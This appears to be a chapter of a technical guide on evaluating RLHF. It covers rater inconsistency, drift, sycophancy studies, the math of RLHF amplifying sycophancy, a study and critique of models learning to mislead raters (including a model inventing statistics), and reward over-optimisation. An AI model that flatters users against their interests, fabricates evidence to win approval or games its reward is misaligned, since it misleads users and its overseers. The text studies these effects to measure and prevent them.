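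Some raters disagree even when the question is clear, because people want different things. In the *PluriHarms* dataset (2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, and many of the prompts were chosen to divide opinion. Raters' education and past experience of toxic content, in combination with the prompt's subject, helped explain which prompts they rated as harmful. Training the raters or averaging their scores would not settle this kind of disagreement. Evaluators can report results separately for each group, give the full spread of ratings, or apply a written policy and state that the policy decided the matter.

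### When a rating has no preference behind it

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that raters often have no preferences to report, although all three explanations assume that they do. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types and suggest a different treatment for each.

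To illustrate the types, they searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found 44 cases in which one person had scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | One rater's scores for the same exchange | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
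| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether a celebrity is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Inattention or a confusing task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Keep, and represent differences between people |

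The counts cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so they do not show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The labels also depend on the researchers' opinion of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about a given exchange. PRISM's participants rated answers within whole conversations, and some may have had a reason to like a greeting less the second time.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests. An evaluator can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the answers, or compare a rater's responses across several items about the same value. Inconsistent ratings of a repeated item suggest a non-attitude, while sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference. None of these tests catches a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because that rater is consistent. Interviews can reveal such readings, as can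 a statistical comparison of how different groups answer the same items.

PluriHarms used seven pairs of similar prompts to check whether wording affected raters' judgments. A single researcher decided that three of the pairs were equivalent, and on those, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. But raters as a group also scored the rephrased version 15 points lower, so they may have seen a difference that the researcher did not. In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be worse, and 7.9% of the paired ratings put the prompts in the wrong order by more than 15 points.

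The paper's main result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100, but its appendix supports a smaller effect. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about half as much. In simulated panels of five, using only consistent raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and using only inconsistent raters flipped 11 verdicts. The 18.6% probably comes from adding these two counts, which gives 28 prompts.

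Even the smaller effect would matter to a safety team, but that does not mean the team should filter out inconsistent raters. The more consistent raters were also stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to that person's scores in general. Someone who rates nearly everything in a theme close to 100 has little room to vary and will look consistent. Removing raters who look inconsistent may therefore remove people with more permissive views. The researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering improves the models trained on the data.

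They also concede that many ordinary comparisons probably rest on stable preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better than the other. The three-day retest supports this, since verdicts of "much better" were the most consistent. The doubts are greatest for close calls and for questions about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or gives appropriate emotional support.

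### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

Some evaluators ask raters to explain their votes, hoping that an explanation shows a considered judgment. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method from psychology. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of two faces. The experimenters then secretly handed them the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure known as choice blindness.

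Wu recruited 50 people online to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each. After four of these choices, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one the person had selected and asked them to justify the choice. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant had chosen an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

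The 91% overstates how often people adopted the opposite view. In 69 cases the explanation matched the answer the person had really chosen, which suggests that they remembered their reasons and hardly looked at the page. Another 71 explanations were too vague to match to either answer. In the remaining 42 cases, or 21%, people defended details of an answer they had rejected. The page showed only one answer, whereas professional rating tools often show both. Many of the pairs were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor proof of a firm preference, and that raters cannot be relied on to notice when software reverses their votes. It does not show that the original choices were arbitrary.

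Later stages of training may not expose such errors either. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels used to train a small reward model, its accuracy on untouched test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing them on the clearest 30%, and human votes are least stable on close pairs.

### The rater's state

Tiredness or distress could also change what a rater prefers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend long shifts on disturbing material may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation over those that move on to practical help. This is a hypothesis, and they propose a way to test it. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators, and nobody has shown that strain altered the preference data behind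 any particular model.

The argument for taking the idea seriously is that more data would not remove the effect. If a fraction *f* of votes comes from raters in an altered state, and that state changes the chance of preferring an answer by δ, the average preference moves by

f × δ

If a bias shifts 20% of votes by 15 percentage points toward one response, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more votes averages out random errors, but it doesn't remove a shift that goes in the same direction for many raters.

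Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that outsiders could run on finished models. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, with at least five answers to each prompt. Software would measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much of it offers practical help. If the hypothesis is right, the validating style should be concentrated in the answers to distressed users. But a developer might have wanted that style, so researchers cannot identify the cause from the audit alone. They also need records of what each rater saw and when. A company with its own raters already has those records, and it could give raters the same comparisons at the start and end of a shift, or before and after a batch of distressing prompts.

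### Standards that rise over time

Raters' standards can also shift together over months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only comparisons between "frozen" models, which were either dated versions that the developer had promised not to change or models with fixed, public weights. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who chose "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It rose in all 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

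The ranking of the models was much steadier. In 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat at about 66.5%, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share had dipped in 2023, when there were few votes and few models.

A change in who was voting cannot explain the whole rise. Voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month became 1.90 points more likely each month to vote "both are bad". Newcomers' first recorded votes were also 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that they arrived. Harder prompts are a more serious rival explanation. The rise barely changed when the researchers adjusted for language, subject and difficulty, and it persisted on easy English prompts. But the records did not include the text of the prompts, so the researchers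 could not compare votes on identical questions. They also could not tell whether voters had raised their standards or become better at spotting flaws.

This drift also affects win rates, because the usual formula counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose the stronger model always wins 66.5% of decisive votes. If decisive votes fall from 64% of the total to 50%, its win rate falls from 61% to 58%, although raters have not changed their minds about which model is better. An evaluator who compares win rates from different months should therefore also report the share of decisive votes each model won.

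Evaluators can use frozen models to correct absolute ratings for changes in the voters. Suppose that between January and April the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 12% to 18% for a company's product. Over the same period, it rises from 15% to 20% for pairs of frozen models judged by the same kind of voters on similar prompts. Because the frozen models did not change, the evaluator attributes 5 points of the product's 6-point rise to the voters and the remaining point to a possible decline in the product. Chen and colleagues tested this method on 18 frozen models, correcting each with votes on pairs that did not include it. The correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company should still publish the uncorrected figure, since customers who expect more really are less satisfied.

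The data end in August 2024, so they do not show whether standards have kept rising at this pace. They also come from volunteers who enjoy comparing chatbots, and paid raters with written criteria may drift less.

### Checks a project can run

Showing raters some items twice is the cheapest way to check their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. In a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. To judge an individual's reliability, Ghafouri and colleagues advise 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is too many for a small study of ten people casting 50 votes each. Five repeats per person would give such a study 50 repeats, enough to estimate the panel's consistency to within about 12 percentage points.

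Some repeats should swap the order of the answers. If raters confirm 80% of their verdicts when the order stays the same but only 65% when it changes, position is influencing their votes. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reversed the order in all its repeats. Its raters, who scored how similar two answers were, gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for meaning. They also gave the top score to 46 of 48 pairs of identical answers. In a preference study, raters should judge identical answers a tie, and if they tend to favor one side, position is affecting their votes.

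An evaluator can test whether a question's wording affects judgments without collecting extra votes by randomly giving each rater one of two versions. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" ask for the same thing, so a clear difference in the results means that the wording affected them. "Is this response accurate and complete?" would not be a fair rewording of "Is this response accurate?", because it adds a second requirement. Asking a few raters what they took the question to mean can reveal differences in interpretation that comparing the two versions would miss.

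To track drift in raters' judgments, the team saves a set of prompts, each with two answers, and mixes them into every later round of rating. The set includes pairs where one answer is clearly better and pairs where the two are close. Saved answers are a stricter reference than a frozen model, because the frozen model's answers still vary with the new prompts it is given each month. For each pair, raters should say which answer is better and, separately, whether each answer is acceptable, so that the team doesn't mistake a change in standards for a change in preference.

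## When raters approve answers that are flattering or wrong

Raters can agree with one another and repeat their own verdicts a week later, yet still approve a bad answer. Consistency checks catch random error and drift, but a mistake that most raters share looks like a stable preference. This matters for judging RLHF because people tend to favour answers that agree with them, and people who are short of time approve wrong answers that look right.

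### How often models take the user's side

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Early tests checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as "Nice is the capital of France." *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studied personal advice, where there is seldom a fact to check. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the reply flatters the user even though it contradicts what they wrote.

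The researchers tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier, among them GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. One set of prompts held 3,027 requests for advice, each paired with a reply from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. GPT-4o then labelled every reply, human or machine, by whether it explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The action endorsement rate is

endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + explicitly disapproving replies)

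On requests for advice, models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did. People endorsed the user in 39% of cases. A table in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives rates between 77% and 94% for the 11 models, with an average of about 87%, so the gap is about 48 percentage points. The article's summary reports that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but this figure is also a gap in percentage points. Read literally, it would mean the models' rate was only about 58%.

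The rate leaves out replies that took no explicit stance, which made up 68% of the human replies and between 57% and 86% of each model's. The researchers dropped these because their annotators could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. Among all replies, the preprint's table shows explicit endorsement in about 25% of the models' replies and 12% of the human ones. The ratio is still about two to one, but the gap shrinks to 13 percentage points, and two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, endorse users about as often as people do.

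Models also sided with users whom other people had judged to be in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community's answer was yes. The models cleared the writer in 51% of cases. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable, while a human reply explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. On a third set of prompts, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, the average endorsement rate was 47%, but it varied widely between developers, from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

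### What flattery does to ratings

It matters more to an evaluator whether people reward this behaviour, which Cheng and colleagues tested in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. (The preprint covered two of them, with 1,604 participants.) In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community that they were in the wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight exchanges with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

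The table gives the difference that a flattering reply made, relative to a critical one.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying label (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |

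Participants gave higher marks to the replies that left them surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more, and in the live chat they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

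Few participants seem to have noticed the flattery. In their written reflections, 7% of those with the flattering chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those with the critical one. When the researchers labelled identical replies as coming from a person or an AI, participants rated the "AI" replies lower but changed their minds just as much. Warning raters about machine flattery may therefore lower all their scores without removing the bias.

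The experiments had no neutral condition, which limits what we can conclude from the 9%. The researchers tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. In the live chat, the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts and the critical model blamed every participant regardless of fault, so some participants may have been right to rate it lower. The imagined disputes are better evidence of a rating error, because the community had judged the user to be in the wrong in those cases.

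By contrast, participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. There was also weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The study had 1,500 people make decisions of the kind economists study, such as how to invest or how much money to share. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot and others to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

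Among people who talked to the ordinary chatbot, those who began with opposite leanings ended 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Extra sycophancy weakened this effect but did not reverse it. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would move people with opposite leanings further apart.

Both results can be true. Ratings may rise as an answer moves from blame to support, then fall as the support becomes excessive. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already give close to the amount of validation that users like best. The subject probably matters too, since advice about an investment hurts less than being told that you wronged your sister. An evaluator should not assume a fixed 9% bonus for flattery, because the size of the bias depends on the prompts and the answers being compared.

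### How training amplifies a small bias

Training on ratings that reward flattery changes how often the model flatters. This is a larger problem than inflated ratings, which an evaluator could correct if flattery only added a few percent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when and how training has this effect. They define sycophancy more narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the prompt expresses or implies. Each answer to such a prompt either agrees with the user or corrects them.

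Their analysis starts from the standard RLHF objective. Averaged over the model's answers, its penalty for straying from the starting model is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model shifts probability towards answers it used to give rarely. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give only the highest-scoring answer. With it, the best compromise is

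π(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

The model keeps its original probability for each answer, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty and therefore a large factor. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this weight, so a weight of 0.1 here is a β of 10 in their paper.)

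Suppose the reward depends only on whether an answer agrees with the user, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The reward model reproduces that preference with a gap in score of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Before training, the model agreed with the false belief 40% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.405 / 0.1), which equals 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

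New odds of agreeing = (0.4 / 0.6) × 57.7 ≈ 38.4

New rate of agreeing = 38.4 / 39.4 ≈ 97%

The result depends heavily on the penalty.

| Penalty weight β | Rate of agreeing after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

Two in five raters preferred the correction, but at the lowest penalty weight the model hardly ever gives one. The objective doesn't keep the model's answers in proportion to the raters' votes. If agreement scores even slightly higher than correction, every shift towards it increases the reward, and only the penalty limits the shift.

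This change would look like progress if measured by win rate. If the same raters compared the two models on these prompts, the new model would win about 56% of the time, because it more often gives the answer that 60% of raters prefer. But it would endorse false beliefs 97% of the time, up from 40% for the old model.

A model that almost never agrees with a false belief gives training less agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect vanishes when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge. The model has to be very confident, though. With the same reward gap and a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that started out agreeing 1% of the time would end at 37%, and one that started at 0.1% would end at 5%.

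Real rewards depend on much besides agreement. In general, sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When the penalty weight β is large, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards, but when β is small, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh all the others. Suppose every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.5, and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 1. Agreeing answers then average 0.35 points less than corrections. With a penalty weight of 1, the model's rate of agreeing falls from 40% to 35%. With a weight of 0.1, it rises above 99% because the model learns to give the charming answer. A developer who checks only the average scores from a reward model would miss this increase.

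Only comparisons between an answer that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it can create a reward gap between the two kinds of answer. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the average log-odds of those comparisons determine which kind gets the higher reward, and it can be the kind that gets fewer votes. For example, raters might favour the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it by 98 to 2 in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. Agreement then wins 54% of the votes, but the average log-odds are slightly negative and the reward model gives correction a slightly higher reward, because the strong rejection in one pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine.

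### Why raters favour agreement, and a correction

A rater may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, even if the rater doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and think the answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason is common, the bias will be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they have not tested this. If they are right, evaluators could ask the prompt's writer only whether the answer met the request and ask someone else whether its facts are accurate.

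To stop the amplification, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β × ln(m_agree / m_correct), or zero if that is negative

Here m_agree and m_correct are the averages of e^(r/β) for the two groups of answers. In the first example λ is 0.41, which cancels the reward gap exactly and leaves the model agreeing 40% of the time, as it did at the start. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one is closest in KL divergence to the model ordinary RLHF would have produced.

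The correction only prevents an increase, so the original 40% remains. It also requires the developer to know which prompts contain a false belief and to detect agreement reliably, even when an answer only adopts the user's framing. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

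To test the link between reward and behaviour, the researchers took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts, while the corrections scored higher for most.

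The researchers then drew several answers from a model that had been fine-tuned only with supervised learning and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers per prompt, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised version. But these experiments measured reward models and not raters, so the claim that biased raters produce a biased reward rests on the proofs and on earlier studies of preference data.

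Preference training can also reduce sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama model with the same pretrained weights. The version with newer post-training was sycophantic about a tenth as often. In another pair of models, direct preference optimisation made sycophancy 3.6 times as frequent. When the researchers used the same method specifically to reduce sycophancy, the rate fell from 28% to 2% in one model and from 52% to 28% in another. These results fit the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which sycophancy rises or falls depending on what the reward favours.

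### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Raters can approve a flattering answer because it tells them what they want to hear. They can also approve a wrong answer to a question they have no stake in, because they cannot find the error in the time they have. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes raters approve wrong answers more often, using two tasks with known answers so that they could compare rater approval with correctness.

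In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and none saw the same question twice.

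The reading model was trained twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward model trained on general Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded for passing simple tests. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it had a large effect on the raters.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after RLHF |
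|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters took for correct. It rose by about 24 percentage points in both versions of the reading task and by 18 points in programming. With the first reward model, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

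Reduced effort does not explain why raters made more errors after RLHF. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The increase also didn't come from a few gullible raters, since the error rate rose for more than 70% of raters in each version of the reading task and for nine of the ten programmers.

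RLHF changed the answers. Before it, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss, and some switched from defending one option to defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent and used better-chosen or invented evidence. In one case, the trained model made up economic statistics to support a wrong answer, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters could not easily follow them and had to rely on their own tests, which even wrong programs could pass.

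As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of an imitation of human judgment. Those models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when their answers were wrong. This suggests that the problem came from flaws in the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the reading experiment and found that its training setup gave the model little chance to learn the right answers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward model was given the question, the two options and the model's argument, but never the story, so it could be used to score how good an argument sounded but not whether it was true.

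The model in training also saw very little of the story, because the software cut the text off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that in 86% to 88% of cases the shortened one didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original training, the model learned to favor a single option, A or B, and gave it in about 98% of its answers. This is a sensible strategy when a model can't determine the answer and its reward depends only on the argument.

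They then repaired the setup by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy, the true objective, now rose along with the trained reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. A training curve in their appendix shows accuracy rising from 36% to 70%, perhaps because the untrained model often failed to finish its answer in the required format.

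The original researchers said they left the passage out of the reward model's input deliberately. They argued that real raters with little time cannot check a long passage, so a reward model without it imitates realistic supervision. They added that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. The defense has some merit, since a passage of 5,000 tokens runs to about 3,700 words, which takes most people around a quarter of an hour to read, and the raters had three minutes. But a hurried rater can still look up a quotation in the passage, and the reward model could not. The paper also did not mention either restriction, and it presented the setup as standard.

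In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only the version of the reading task that used Arena votes. They could not test every change separately because each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days. They also did not repeat the human study, so their results show what happened to accuracy but not whether raters would find the repaired model's remaining errors more convincing than before.

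One of their own tests also complicates their explanation. When they kept the new model but again left stories missing or shortened, accuracy stayed near chance, but the "reward hacking" did not return. The lack of information explains why the model failed to learn, but cannot by itself explain the original pattern. The older model or some other change must have contributed. Their definition of reward hacking also required accuracy to fall as the reward rose, whereas Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while accuracy hardly moved.

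The programming result holds up better. The software shortened some problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, and the limit may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. Nobody has rerun that experiment with the flaws fixed, but when Chandna and colleagues first posted their critique in December 2025, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect in programming.

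### What survives the critique

The study no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading by default, and its figures of 24 and 18 points should not serve as estimates for other projects. A narrower version of the human result still stands. A model whose reward came from a judge that could not check its facts became better at persuading people, even though those people had the passage and were paid to get the answer right.

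The same condition can arise in well-run projects without any bug. Raters often do not have enough time to verify a summary of a 200-page contract, a medical explanation or a large change to a program. If the model cannot reliably get such tasks right, the easiest way for it to get a higher reward is to make its answers more convincing. The repaired experiment suggests that this danger is much smaller when the model has what it needs to answer correctly and the reward model has what it needs to check the answer.

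*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar combination of higher approval and less reliable language when it compared a model before and after RLHF on the Marketplace benchmark. After training, more than 80% of the model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. The model also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression.

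Chandna and colleagues also distinguish paid annotators from users. They accept that optimising for users' feedback has made deployed systems misleading; the best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy in April 2025. But they doubt that training on annotators' judgments does so to the same degree. An annotator with written criteria and no personal stake has less reason to reward flattery than a user who has just described a quarrel. A company that adds thumbs-up ratings from its product to the training data therefore faces a different risk from one that relies on annotators alone.

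An evaluator can measure both errors directly by giving raters some items with known answers. Approval is the sum of two parts:

Approval = accuracy × approval of right answers + (1 − accuracy) × approval of wrong answers

Suppose a model is right half the time, both before and after training, and raters approve 80% of its right answers. If the share of wrong answers they approve (the false positive rate) rises from 41% to 65%, overall approval rises from 60.5% to 72.5% although the model is no more accurate. Having raters judge 100 wrong answers from each version would be enough to detect such a rise, since the 24-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The raters should work under their usual time limits, because with extra time they would catch errors they normally miss.

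To test whether raters favor sycophancy, the evaluator can write prompts that contain a false belief and pair an answer that endorses it with one that politely corrects it, keeping the two similar in length and format. With 200 such pairs, each judged by a different person, a 60% preference for agreement would have a margin of error of about 7 points, which is precise enough to show that the raters are biased. The worked example shows how much training could amplify a bias of that size.

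## Using reward models and AI judges in place of people

A human study of 500 comparisons can show whether one model beats another, but a training run may save dozens of checkpoints, and a team may try many settings. Few projects can pay raters to compare them all, so between human studies, evaluators rely on automated scores from a reward model or an AI judge, a language model that grades or compares answers.

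The easiest score to compute is the average reward on prompts held out from training. If it rises, the model has learned to earn reward on new prompts and hasn't just memorised the training ones. But the scores come from the same reward model that guided the training, so answers that exploit its mistakes count as improvements. Reward-model accuracy, which tests the reward model itself, is the share of labelled pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people chose. An AI judge's win rate comes from side-by-side comparisons like those in a human study, but a language model picks the better answer. It estimates human raters' approval, and its usefulness depends on how closely the judge's choices match people's.

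### Why a rising reward is not success

Training is meant to raise the reward, so a rising curve shows little more than that the optimiser works. Over-optimisation means raising the trained reward past the point where the true objective stops improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where that point lies. Collecting so many measurements from people would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

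They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, the average log ratio on which the RLHF penalty is based, in nats. If the optimised model is about 2.7 times as likely as the starting model to give each of its answers, the divergence is 1 nat. Some of the experiments used best-of-*n* sampling instead of further training the language model. The model writes *n* answers, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The divergence is then ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 1.8 nats for the best of 16 answers and 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

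With best-of-n sampling, the gold score first rose and then fell, along the curve

Gold score = d(a − bd), where d = √KL

Suppose that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, and that the trained reward rises by one point for each unit of *d*.

| d | KL (nats) | Trained reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

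The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 5. By d = 10, the trained reward has doubled, but the gain in gold score has disappeared. These coefficients are illustrative. Reaching the peak, at 25 nats, with best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, far more than the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues tried. Smaller reward models had a larger *b*. With a *b* of 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, or the best of about 147 answers, and the gain is 1.0 instead of 2.5.

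Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with *b* multiplied by log *d* instead of *d*. It moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It acted like stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their settings.

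Random noise in the reward model cannot alone explain the decline. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any measured gain is then noise, but the true quality still rises. For true quality to fall, the reward model's errors must grow as the answers become unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping.

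The experiment covers only part of the problem because the gold model stood in for rater approval. Gao and colleagues point out that their curves do not capture a second gap, between what labellers choose and what people intend. Flattery and persuasive errors that raters approve would therefore add to the measured losses.

### Later tests of the pattern

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimisation and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The win rates followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. Correcting the training for answer length did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

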